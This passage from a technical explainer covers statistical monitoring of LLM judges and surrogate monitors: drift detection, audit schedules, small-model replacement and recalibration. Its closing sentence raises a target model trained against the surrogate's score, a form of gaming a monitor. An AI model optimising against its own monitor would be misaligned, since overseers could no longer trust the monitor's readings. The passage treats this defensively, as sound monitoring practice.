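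In one experiment, switching to another version of the judge raised its average scores by at most 0.07. The test detected this in all 60 runs on one dataset, typically after about 500 new outputs, or 100 rescored ones. With only 50 fixed outputs, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 7% of runs. In another experiment, a stricter scoring prompt made the monitored system seem to have got worse. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the fixed outputs also trigger an alarm no more than 300 outputs after the main alarm, and it was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

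The guarantees of sequential detectors depend on assumptions that real data may violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors replayed on real forecast streams raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting alarms on data known to be clean and checking whether successive observations depend on one another. A surrogate's operator can reduce this dependence by auditing at most one output per conversation.

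### A working schedule

For a service with a million outputs a week and a surrogate that stands in for a judge, a reasonable starting schedule might be:

| Check | Frequency | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| One-token test of the target and the judge | hourly | compare old and new behaviour on stored prompts |
| Random audit of all outputs, with a sequential test | 1,000 a week | recalibrate or refit the surrogate |
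| Random audit of unflagged outputs | 3,000 a week | raise the limit on missed events |
| Rescoring of outputs with human scores | 200 a week | stop using the judge's verdicts until someone has checked them |
| Comparison of readings in the audit and in traffic | weekly | find out how staff chose the audited outputs |

This requires the judge to read about 4,200 outputs a week, or 0.4% of the total. There is little evidence on which schedules work best. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

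*Poodle* (Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl, 2026) proposes a similar cycle for replacing a large model with a small one on a recurring task. The system logs the large model's answers, trains the small model on them, and switches over if the small model does well enough. It then keeps sending a fraction of requests to both models. If quality drops, it goes back to collecting data, choosing a base model or training. The prototype does not yet include continuous monitoring. In a test on film reviews, a small classifier trained on 5,000 labels from a large model reached 0.90 accuracy, compared with 0.937 for the large model.

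The replacement is estimated to save more than $2,230 per million requests compared with GPT-5.5. Sending 1% of those requests to both models would cost a little over $22. The resulting 10,000 comparisons would measure an agreement rate of around 90% to within 0.6 percentage points, but would contain only about one example of an event that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

Recalibration is enough if an audit shows that the readings are too high or too low but still separate the prompts well. The operator should refit the surrogate when prompts with the same reading have clearly different event rates, or when a change in the target has altered the event probabilities. Refitting requires new answers from the current target, but the operator can reuse the stored prompts if they still resemble live traffic.

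The operator has to withdraw some claims before a new surrogate is ready. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes that after a detected change, old calibration guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. An operator should therefore record the target version, sampling settings and dates with every reported rate. After a confirmed change, rates from before the last clean check still describe the old version, but later rates are in doubt. Until the operator has validated the surrogate again, a random audit alone can supply the rate, with a wider margin of error. At a rate of 2%, 1,000 audited outputs give a margin of 0.87 percentage points. If developers have trained the target against the surrogate's score, the operator should withdraw every claim about the trained model that depends on that score alone, even if no check has raised an alarm.
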